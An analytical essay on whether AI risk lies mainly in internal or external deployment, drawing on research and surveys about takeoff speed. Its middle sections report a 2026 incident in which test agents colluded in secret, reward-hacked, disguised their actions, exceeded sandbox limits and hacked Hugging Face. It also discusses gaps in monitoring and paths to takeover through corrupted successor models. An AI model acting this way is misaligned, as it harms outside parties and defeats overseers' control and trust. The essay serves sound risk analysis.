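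The disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is largely about whether competition rewards human control. Narayanan and Kapoor think poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business, and they expect more and more people to supervise AI for a living. They predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Chess is an exception, because a human working with a chess program can hardly do better than let it choose every move. Kulveit and colleagues in effect expect most of the economy to become like chess, in which case a firm that keeps human supervisors is paying them to approve decisions they can hardly improve.

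*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that they underestimate how much superintelligent AI could change. It also suggests that their view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but even if that's correct, it isn't evidence against the view. More concretely, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay leaves out military AI, so it doesn't answer the worry that governments will stop needing soldiers.

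Narayanan and Kapoor expect serious harm outside the lab, including mass surveillance, inequality and damage to democracy, but think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Someone could therefore accept their whole account and agree that most of AI's harm will occur outside the lab, but still think the small remaining chance of a catastrophe lies inside AI companies.

### The 2026 version

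Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more emphasis on rapid progress. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how quickly society changes.

Kapoor and colleagues contrast their position with two others. Some people think superintelligence will remove every obstacle to change, and others treat today's institutions as fixed and try to make the technology fit them. In medicine, for example, the optimists expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, and the skeptics reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years but want to find out whether testing could be made faster and more efficient. If institutions can make such reforms, AI's effects will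 also come faster, so today's bottlenecks may not last.

Kapoor and colleagues give agents long, open-ended tasks to find out how close AI is to automating research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on those where success is easy to verify. Agents' success in Anthropic's April experiment fits this pattern, because the experiment had a clear scoring rubric. But success is also easy to verify in much of AI R&D, so agents could speed it up considerably before they can write a good paper on their own.

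Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore emphasize resilience (society's ability to withstand and adapt to shocks) and treat alignment as only one of many defenses. This approach depends on no company getting far ahead, because if the research loop gave one company models that nobody else could match, other people would have to defend themselves with much weaker AI.

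### Would broad automation matter more than research?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also make an economic argument for looking beyond the lab in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They think that many AI executives, who expect the technology's greatest benefits to come from scientific research, overestimate how much R&D contributes to economic growth.

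From 1988 to 2022, US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year. Roughly half of this came from giving workers more and better equipment. Total factor productivity, which measures how much more an economy produces from the same labor and capital, grew by about 0.8% a year. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.2 percentage points of that to private R&D and a similar amount to public R&D. Together, these make up half of the growth in total factor productivity, but only about a fifth of the growth in output per hour:

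(0.2 + 0.2) / 1.9 ≈ 21%

Erdil and Barnett then compare how output responds to more labor and more R&D. The elasticity of output is roughly the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%. It is about 0.6 for labor, which they estimate is around five times the figure for R&D. Doubling the labor in the economy would therefore raise output by about 52%, while doubling R&D would raise it by about 9%. Even if R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity, which they call an unsupported assumption, the elasticity for R&D would be only about 0.3, and doubling R&D would raise output by 23%. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labor overall as on labor for R&D, so AI companies have a much larger market in ordinary work.

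Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to automate many ordinary jobs before it can fully automate research. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judge that only six can be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and planning studies. By the time AI can do all of this, they argue, it will already have replaced many other workers. AI's effects would be spread across the economy and obvious to everyone well before it transformed science.

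Erdil and Barnett consider a software-driven intelligence explosion unlikely, because research needs experiments as well as ideas. They cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing. If labor and compute in AI research were no easier to substitute and started with equal weight, the formula given earlier implies that unlimited AI labor would make software progress only about five times as fast. They acknowledge that the evidence is poor and that AI research could differ from manufacturing.

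Critics argue that AI research is likely to be automated unusually early. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them is worthwhile even if the first capable systems are expensive to run. Mistakes also matter less in research than in many other jobs, such as surgery, because a researcher can try a hundred ideas and keep the best one. AI companies face little regulation of their own research, and they can train their models on their detailed records of it.

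Developments since 2025 support the critics on this point, because agents already do much of the work of AI R&D. Erdil and Barnett argued that earlier coding tools had brought only marginal gains in research speed, but METR estimates a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, so today's agents may bring larger gains. The argument may still hold for science in general, because these developments don't show that AI can do the physical work of a medical scientist.

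Critics also say that economic growth is the wrong measure of what matters. A cure for cancer would be worth more to people than it added to GDP. Competing governments might use AI first to improve chips, cyberattacks and weapons, even if automating shops and offices would make their citizens richer.

Erdil and Barnett's claim is about economic value, and the most valuable use of AI need not be the most dangerous. Nuclear weapons, for example, are very dangerous but make up a tiny part of the world economy. Even if 99% of AI's economic value came from ordinary work and 1% from AI research, the research could determine how dangerous the ordinary work is by producing a misaligned model that firms then use for all of it.

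The high economic value of AI can also increase the risk from external deployment. Gradual disempowerment happens because replacing people is profitable, so the more money AI can make in ordinary jobs, the harder it will be to keep people in them. But someone who thinks institutions can manage the change could accept the same growth figures and expect mostly benefits.

The order in which AI automates different kinds of work is probably a better guide to risk than the value of that work. If millions of people lose their jobs before AI can run its own research, voters and governments will have a strong reason to pay attention to AI companies by the time the research loop begins. Erdil and Barnett expect public opinion to change profoundly during the earlier waves of automation. If AI research is automated first, as the critics expect, the loop could start while most people's lives have changed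 little.

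## Cases where speed and location come apart

Takeoff speed alone does not seem to determine whether internal or external deployment is riskier. Events at OpenAI in July 2026 count against the idea that internal deployment is fairly safe whenever progress is slow. Some people also argue that AI could become superhuman quickly by working in millions of ordinary jobs, in which case a fast takeoff could depend on external deployment.

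### Handing over research without an explosion

A company can hand its research over to AI without the research getting much faster. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from Apollo Research, defines "Handoff" as the process in which companies delegate all of their AI R&D to agents. Agents first take over the work, then the review of it, and finally the decisions, such as which experiments to run and whether a model is safe to release. According to the companies' own figures, agents already do most of the work and much of the reviewing, but people still make the biggest decisions.

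Pistillo and colleagues argue that the resulting risk of losing control does not depend on an intelligence explosion, because a misaligned agent can corrupt its successor at any pace. Human oversight also weakens. People mostly see the small share of activity that other agents have flagged for them. Reviewers have too much output to check, so they either approve work they don't fully understand or delegate the reviewing too. Once agents also set the research priorities, people may no longer know which goals the research serves.

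Suppose a research project takes 100 days. The company spends 70 of them waiting for experiments to finish and 30 waiting for people to read results and make decisions. If agents could do the human part instantly, the project would take 70 days, so research would be about 1.4 times as fast. This speedup is too small to count as an explosion, but a company with close rivals might still want it, and no human would then be checking the work.

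If the experiments took 95 of the 100 days, removing people would save only five days, and the company would have less reason to do it. The pressure to hand research over to AI therefore depends partly on how much time this saves, but it can be strong at speeds far below those of an intelligence explosion. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its model Claude spends around 80% of session time waiting for human input.

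Slow progress gives people more time to catch a misaligned agent, but the extra time helps only if they can recognize one. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that developers had trained to be misaligned. They also accept that an intelligence explosion would make this problem much worse, because hidden sabotage would be even harder to spot.

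In May 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small deployments that ran without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

### The Hugging Face incident

Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorized way to communicate and worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Ajeya Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Greenblatt and Cotra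 both worked on an independent investigation of the incident by METR and Redwood Research.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never intended to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

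The known damage was limited. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered the models it hosts for the public, and OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data. So the world was nowhere near a point of no return. But the cause was inside one company and some of the harm was at another, and no customer had ever used the model that caused most of that harm.

This incident happened without an intelligence explosion. A few months later, METR's estimate for Anthropic was that AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. The incident was possible because of how capable the agents were, regardless of how long they had taken to get there. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports OpenAI's view that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A company that reached a dangerous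 level of capability after ten years of steady progress could face much the same problem.

Slow progress should give people time to notice warning signs, but they may not act on them. OpenAI had several weeks of warning before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI began to stop the tests only on July 19, about a week after the break-in.

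Greenblatt says the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, and they then spent days on more ambitious schemes. Even in a takeoff that lasts decades, a group of agents could do a lot of damage in a few days.

After the discovery, though, the relatively slow pace of progress did help. OpenAI paused some of its training, moved staff to security and safety work, and still had its largest planned training run on hold in late August. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would give up far more by stopping for a month, especially if a rival kept going.

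There is some doubt about whether the incident counts as internal deployment. Axios describes the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta as "pre-deployment testing", and the OpenAI models were hacking partly because the company had asked them to hack something, an instruction that an agent helping staff write code doesn't have. Pistillo and colleagues, however, count these incidents as internal deployment. Under either classification, some of this risk exists at every takeoff speed, because testing has to come before release.

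### Were the agents cheating or going rogue?

OpenAI says a main cause was reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task in a way the developers did not intend. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says that the agent cheated at its task and has "not gone rogue." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is fair if it means behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model had developed malicious goals of its own. He points out that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

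Cotra had expected to find agents stealing answers. In fact, they could already produce the answers and were worried that the automatic scorer would notice how they had done it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn more about the scorer so they could fool it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and in about 7% of the records that the investigators studied, an agent had disguised what it was doing. (OpenAI says the scorer didn't check for what the agents feared, so their efforts gained them nothing. Some agents also refused to take part.)

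Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thought that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company. From there, they could recruit newer models and weaken the company's security until they controlled its research. This is her personal judgment about a trend, based largely on one striking case.

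Handoff is less worrying if the agents were only cheating, because an agent that wants a high score has no obvious reason to plan for what happens after scoring, let alone to corrupt the next generation of models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits on hard tasks, but that, outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of none that took extreme actions to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face agents did seek access and allies, but mostly to get a better score.

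Cheating can still spread through the research loop even if no agent plans it. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind its research model had rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment, and that the agents did this more often as training went on. An agent with this habit might fake the results of a safety experiment because a good result earns a good score. If the company relied on that experiment to approve its next model, the consequences could be much the same as if the agent had lied to protect a hidden goal.

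### Safeguards on tests and on products

OpenAI's products had much stronger safeguards than its tests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran without the instructions, safety filters and automatic reviews that the company uses for customers. OpenAI also had a system that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. It covered most of the coding agents that staff used, but not these tests. The company says that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

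OpenAI later measured the effect of the product safeguards. When it gave a model the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the model's tendency to break into computer infrastructure during the test fell by a factor of more than 100.

OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards because it wanted to know what its models could do at their most capable, and it can't measure how well a model hacks if the model keeps refusing to. As a result, some of the company's most capable agents were also among its least restricted.

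The hundredfold figure comes from OpenAI's own test, which it designed after the incident. The figure also applies to each agent's behavior, not to the total risk. If agents outside the company were 100 times less likely to break into something on a given task but did 1,000 times as many such tasks, they would cause ten times as many break-ins. The incident therefore shows that internal risk can be serious at an ordinary pace of progress, but not that it is greater than external risk.

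### A fast takeoff that runs on customers

The second challenge to the link between speed and location comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who complains in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that language models don't improve with practice. He compares using one to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get a single attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes notes for the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. Nobody would learn to play that way. A human video editor, by contrast, gets better every month by noticing what the boss likes and what went wrong last time.

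The missing ability is continual learning, in which a model keeps gaining knowledge and skills while people use it, usually through changes to its weights. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains that most current models stay fixed because learning a new task tends to make them worse at old ones.

If developers solved this, Patel thinks there could be a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Copies of one model would take jobs throughout the economy and learn from them, as people do. The company could then combine what all the copies had learned into one model, which is impossible with people's memories. A model that had practiced every job might soon be superintelligent for practical purposes, even if nobody discovered a better algorithm.

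A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years gets 80,000 hours of practice. A million copies of an AI working eight hours a day would get 8 million hours, or 100 careers' worth, every day. They would learn less than 100 times as much as one person does in a career, because many copies would see the same things, and the millionth tax adviser would probably learn little that the first thousand had not. But the copies could work in thousands of different jobs.

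Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes how this might work by the end of 2027. An AI works alongside someone for a week and learns how the organization operates. If the person is happy with the result, the company trains the underlying model to match the experienced copy's predictions. This stores the useful lessons without making the model memorize everything that happened. The AI might also build simulations of its work and practice in them, though Patel considers this much more speculative. The improved model then goes back to work and learns something slightly harder.

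A cycle like this could take a week, while a large new training run can take months. In that sense, takeoff could be very fast. But it would depend on customers, which the argument from fast takeoff leaves out, and it would be hard to keep secret. Patel expects companies to release early, flawed versions of continual learning, so the public would have plenty of warning.

Patel admits that pooling is difficult. One existing coding tool learns from its users, but it learns the same narrow skill from more than 400 million requests a day. A week in one office provides far less data, and the lessons differ from office to office. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that the problem is important, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic about solving it. In 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI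 would learn office jobs as well as a person does.

Slow adoption could also delay the process. If hospitals take ten years to trust an AI with patients, the AI will take at least that long to learn medicine by practicing it. A broadly deployed explosion therefore requires firms to adopt AI quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt they will.

### Can a company build superintelligence without leaving the lab?

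Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, goes further than Patel and argues that broad superintelligence can't come from a data center alone. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed thinks an AI that improved itself against tests inside a lab would keep raising its scores without becoming much better at tasks outside the lab.

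His argument starts from the claim that most skills take practice. Programmers have left behind billions of lines of working code, so a model can learn from the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. Learning to run a company from these would be like learning chess from commentary without ever seeing a game. A more efficient learner wouldn't help, because the data it needs doesn't exist.

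Reed thinks simulations wouldn't solve this either, because an AI that has never won an election can't tell whether its simulated election is realistic. And some facts don't exist until people act, such as which of two new products customers will prefer. Scores can mislead even in coding, where Reed says human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test.

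Patel adds that practice has to be repeatable. AI has learned to use websites more slowly than it has learned to code, even though it is easy to check whether an AI has ordered the right item. A thousand agents can attempt the same coding problem on identical copies of a program, but an online store will block a thousand agents that attempt the same purchase. Developers can build a copy of the store, but they can't copy a court case or a political campaign and run it a thousand times.

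If Reed is right, AI policy's growing attention to internal deployment may be a mistake, as he says himself. Progress would come from slow and expensive work with customers, and the organizations that hold data about real work would have a lot of influence over it. (He also warns readers that he makes bold claims, often flippantly.)

The main objection is that a research loop requires skill at only one job, AI research, which the company already does in-house. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that an AI company can watch its agents do real AI research every day, see where they fail and train them on it. The agents would need to invent a method of learning that requires as little data as a human does. The company could then deploy a system that learns this way, and a few months of experience in the world might be enough for it to pick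 up skills the agents lacked, such as how to win elections.

Reed doubts that agents could develop such a method without a wide variety of real problems to test it on. Forethought replies that methods of learning carry over to new areas much better than trained models do. A model trained on chess is useless at Go, but the same training method produced champions at both. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images and sound.

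Forethought still expects shortages of data to slow the loop. Models understand today's techniques partly because people have written millions of explanations and examples. When agents invent a new technique, no such material exists, so they may be worse at using it than at using the old one. They also have nobody to copy once they surpass the best human experts. But Forethought thinks each of these problems makes every step harder by about the same amount, so if each step would otherwise have taken less time than the last, it still will.

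The objection is convincing for AI research, where results are comparatively easy to check. It is less convincing for skills like diplomacy, where even an excellent learner might need years to see how its decisions turn out. How much this matters for risk depends on which skills a catastrophe requires. Hacking is easy to score and repeat, and OpenAI's agents were good enough at it to break into a real company without ever having been deployed to customers. METR's *Progress Report* found agents significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and understanding opponents. An AI that had only worked in a lab might therefore be able to break into many systems before it was any good at holding on to power.

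### When deployment becomes training

Continual learning would also make internal and external deployment harder to tell apart. Today, a company trains a model, freezes it, tests it and then releases it. It may train a later version on customer feedback, but the released model doesn't change as people use it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes what happens when the model isn't frozen.

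In one example, a coding assistant called CodeBot passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Sometimes it refuses a request, and the user objects that they are a security professional, which is usually true. Over thousands of conversations, CodeBot learns that people who object tend to have good reasons, and it refuses less and less. After six months, the test results no longer describe how it behaves, even though nobody has attacked it. The same process might also erase other parts of its safety training, because the model stores what it learned about safety in the weights that keep changing.

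In the two-step takeover described earlier, a company's internal AI gives its successor bad goals before release. With continual learning, a model could instead have good goals at release and acquire bad ones while customers use it. Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* raises the possibility that users could deliberately plant harmful tendencies in a model that pools what it learns from all of them. If the company then used the updated model for its own research, a problem that began with customers would enter the research loop.

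Continual learning would also give companies a reason to release their best models sooner. Patel points out that if a company held back such a model for four months, roughly as Anthropic did with Mythos, it would lose four months of experience to any rival that released earlier, even if the rival's model started out worse. The gap between internal and public models could therefore shrink just as progress became fastest, contrary to the argument from fast takeoff.

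Companies might avoid the trade-off by doing more kinds of work themselves. Reed suggests that an AI company could build its own factories and have the workers wear cameras, or take over entire industries one at a time. An AI that ran a company's own law firms and factories would technically still be deployed internally, but its effects would be much more like those of external deployment.

### One kind of risk after the other

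A takeoff can also go through several stages, each with the danger in a different place. Forethought expects companies to keep making models larger until AI matches humans at AI research. It then expects a software explosion in a data center, followed by broad deployment as AI learns thousands of other jobs. *Tales of takeover in CCF world*, a blog post about Davidson's forecast, likewise describes a continuous but fast takeoff in which people give millions of AI assistants control of large parts of the economy.

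Suppose the research loop finishes inside one company and produces a superintelligence that does what its developers want. The company releases it, and firms and governments start to rely on it. thezvi regards gradual disempowerment as the default outcome at that point, even if developers have solved alignment. The fastest part of the takeoff would then have happened inside the company without a catastrophe, and the point of no return would come later, outside it.

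External deployment can carry more risk than internal deployment even when takeoff is fast. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% during the internal stage, and 30% during the external stage for a world that survives the first, the external stage contributes 80% of 30%, or 24%, to the overall risk, which is more than the internal stage's 20%. If the chance of catastrophe in the internal stage were 40%, the external stage would contribute only 18%, and internal deployment would carry more risk.

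The 30% could be far too high. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that aligned AI might make better decisions than people do, so refusing to hand over some decisions could be a grave mistake. People might also be able to fix the problems of disempowerment as they appeared, whereas a takeover or a coup might not become obvious until it was too late to stop. But they could do this only if the external stage were slow enough for them to respond.

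A slow period of external deployment can also lead to a fast internal takeoff. Suppose the research loop stalls in 2028 because the company doesn't have enough chips for its experiments. The company keeps selling AI for office work, and over the next ten years its customers pay for much larger data centers. The loop then has the chips it needs, and a software explosion begins inside the company. An observer during those ten years could reasonably have concluded that takeoff was slow and that the danger lay in the wider economy.

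Patel observes that AI companies' revenues have so far grown faster than their supply of computing, so customers can plausibly pay for a large expansion. But Reed mentions that these companies may find it harder to raise money if businesses adopt AI slowly, and the later explosion might then never happen.

### The variables besides speed

In all of these cases, where the risk lies also depends on the source of improvement, the gap between internal and public systems, the number of leading actors, and the strength of safeguards in each setting.

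One way to identify the source of improvement is to ask what would happen if a company lost its customers. A company that improves its models through its own experiments could keep doing so until it ran out of money. A company whose models learn from the work they do for customers would lose both its income and its main source of progress. Takeoffs driven by these two processes could be equally fast, but the first kind could finish in secret, while the second could hardly begin without public use of the models.

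When a developer's internal models are far more capable than public ones, outsiders face systems they can't match or even study. Narrowing that gap gives outsiders better defenses but also gives more people access to dangerous abilities. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its Hugging Face agents soon, and warns that people may then use those models for deliberate attacks.

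With more leading companies, something is more likely to go wrong inside at least one of them. If each company had an independent 4% chance of losing control of its AI, the risk would be 4% with one company and about 18% with five. The failures probably wouldn't be independent, since the companies use similar methods. On the other hand, five companies can keep each other from gaining too much power, though that balance may not last. Pistillo and colleagues quote companies that expect an early lead could become permanent once models help build their successors. Patel expects continual learning to have a similar effect, because the best model would attract the most work and learn the most from it, and customers would be reluctant to replace an AI that knew their business.

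Safeguards can change faster than the other three. By late August, OpenAI required monitoring of models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools in training or testing. If the monitoring works, it makes the company's internal tests safer whether takeoff lasts months or decades.

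## Whether views on takeoff predict views on where risk lies

People's views on takeoff speed might predict whether they think internal or external deployment is riskier, even if takeoff speed itself doesn't settle which is. No large survey seems to have included both questions. Several have covered parts of the topic, though, and some prominent AI safety researchers have argued that beliefs about takeoff shape much of the debate.

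### How speed could shape people's views

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in 2022 that takeoff speed changes what AI safety work is for. In a slow takeoff, AI systems misbehave in ordinary products long before they can endanger everyone. Companies then have commercial reasons to fix many of the problems, so people worried about catastrophe should look for those that companies will neglect. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so the people already worried have to do most of the research. Shlegeris said he had sometimes misunderstood colleagues because he was assuming a fast takeoff without realizing it.

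One commenter replied that a slow takeoff might only teach developers to hide the problems, and gave Facebook's news feed as an example. Shlegeris thought most AI researchers could see that the feed was optimized for clicks in a way people disliked. The commenter answered that Facebook has a reason to fix the faults its users notice, but not the ones they can't see. A company that keeps fixing visible faults could make its system look better each year without making it safer.

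If Shlegeris is right, years of commercial use should make AI safer before it takes over AI research, so people who expect a slow takeoff have less reason to fear internal deployment. But if the commenter is right, hidden flaws could survive those years and still be present when AI takes over the research. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both views. It exposed a serious problem well before AI could take over the world, but some of the agents had disguised what they were doing.

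Cotra argues more broadly that most of the remaining disagreement about how imminent the risk is and what to do about it comes from different views on takeoff speed. A decade ago, people argued about whether human-level AI was 20 years away or more than a century. Now even many skeptics expect it within ten years, so she thinks the real dispute is over how quickly it will transform the physical world.

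This dispute can look larger than it is when people define human-level AI differently. Cotra suspects that people who expect human-level AI very soon often have a weaker system in mind, which makes the takeoff they forecast look longer.

Cotra's claim is mainly about how great the danger is. Two people could disagree about that because they expect different takeoff speeds, and still both think most of the danger lies inside AI companies.

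### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

The most relevant evidence comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

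Twenty of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen expressed some skepticism about explosive growth, so at least 11 did both. Many of their concerns don't depend on explosive growth. Eighteen said that automated AI research would amplify other risks, and 17 feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it.

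Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to keep more and more of the systems with advanced coding or research abilities to themselves. But of the 20 people who clearly addressed whether companies would keep models that could speed up AI research internal, only ten expected them to. Four expected public release, and six gave answers in between.

These results are compatible because someone can expect more internal use without expecting companies to stop selling AI. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes the middle group as expecting some kind of hybrid. For example, a company might sell a smaller model trained on the outputs of its best one and keep the best one for itself. Someone who predicted this could be among the 17 but not among the ten. The ten and the six people in the middle group total only 16, so at least one of the 17 must have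 expected public release or had no clear view on it.

The most common reason for expecting internal use, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing such a model would help a company's rivals. Ten interviewees mentioned scarce computing power, since chips that serve customers can't run research at the same time. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. Six thought companies would worry about others misusing or copying the model.

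On the other side, ten interviewees pointed to companies' need for revenue and investment. A startup founder said many researchers think mainly about superintelligence, while the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year. Four said AI companies know little about most other industries, so they may gain more by selling AI to people who know those industries. Three doubted that a company could keep its lead secret for long, because employees change jobs and rivals make the same discoveries.

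Seven people thought governments might stop companies from keeping such powerful models to themselves, and one imagined the FBI raiding the companies. The US government did intervene in June 2026, but its intervention cut off public access to Fable 5 for a few weeks.

The hybrid prediction has been the most accurate so far. Field and colleagues asked about AI that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models, and the coding agents that companies now sell can do that. But Anthropic also used Mythos Preview internally for more than three months before the public could use a model of that class.

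### Company researchers and academics

Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Of the 21 interviewees who gave a clear answer, 12 thought current trends could continue until AI matched human AI researchers. The skeptics thought AI might first need a breakthrough in something like memory, creativity or the ability to recognize a good idea.

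Interviewees offered several explanations for the split. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, where they see new models before anyone else. One interviewee said that people inside the labs had seen earlier arguments for skepticism proved false. AI companies also have a financial incentive to exaggerate their progress. Academics, on the other hand, can harm their reputations by taking the subject seriously. A PhD student said that anyone who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

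The study by Field and colleagues comes close to showing that beliefs about takeoff go with beliefs about where the risk lies, but neither its main text nor its appendices compare each person's view of takeoff with their view of deployment. It reports that people who expected internal deployment were more likely to worry about oversight and a lack of outside scrutiny. This links expected deployment to a type of concern, but doesn't link either to takeoff speed.

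A forecasting researcher quoted in an appendix said that if companies used their most advanced systems only internally, this would be a sign of a fast takeoff. So even if beliefs about takeoff speed and about where risk lies go together, the belief about takeoff may not come first. Someone could notice that companies are becoming more secretive and conclude that takeoff will be fast.

An interviewee's employer is also a poor guide to their beliefs about takeoff. One researcher at a leading company thought AI would improve itself gradually and observably, while one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

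The sample wasn't random either. Ten interviewees came through professional contacts or recommendations from other participants, and the 157 people who didn't take part may have been less interested in the subject. Field alone identified the themes in the interviews, so nobody checked whether a second reader would find the same ones. Anthropic's Claude sorted the answers for the charts, including the one on deployment.

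Even a direct comparison would have been weak evidence with so few people. Suppose ten of the 20 with clear views on deployment had expected a fast takeoff, and seven of those ten had predicted internal use, compared with three of the other ten. If the two beliefs were unrelated, a difference at least that large in either direction would still appear about 18% of the time.

### What larger surveys have asked

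Other surveys provide more evidence on whether takeoff speed explains disagreement over the size of the risk. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions). After eight weeks of discussion, the median concerned participant still saw a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median skeptic saw a 0.12% chance.

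The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave an 88% chance. The institute also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, but the skeptics' was 2450. These answers closely match the pattern Cotra describes.

The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

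In a smaller survey, METR (2025) and the institute asked about the speed of AI progress separately from its consequences. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that progress would triple in speed, so that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI had already beaten human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, their estimates were close, at 20.5% and 18%.

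The experts and superforecasters disagreed about what would happen next. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a year, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but this didn't close the gap.

Whether this counts against Cotra depends on what takeoff speed means. If it means the speed of AI progress, people can agree about it and still disagree enormously about the danger. But many superforecasters doubted that AI could overcome physical obstacles quickly, and Cotra would call that a disagreement about takeoff. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that experts' disagreements about AI's economic effects came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable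 AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how quickly AI would improve.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also asked people to imagine different rates of progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The survey defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one.

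The experts also thought rapid progress would make AI more harmful in the wider world. Their median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $70 billion in the rapid scenario and $46 billion in the slow one. They gave a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two more of the largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Expecting fast progress can therefore also make someone more worried about external deployment. The survey doesn't show which kind of risk grows more, and its scenarios describe how capable AI will be in 2030 rather than how long takeoff lasts.

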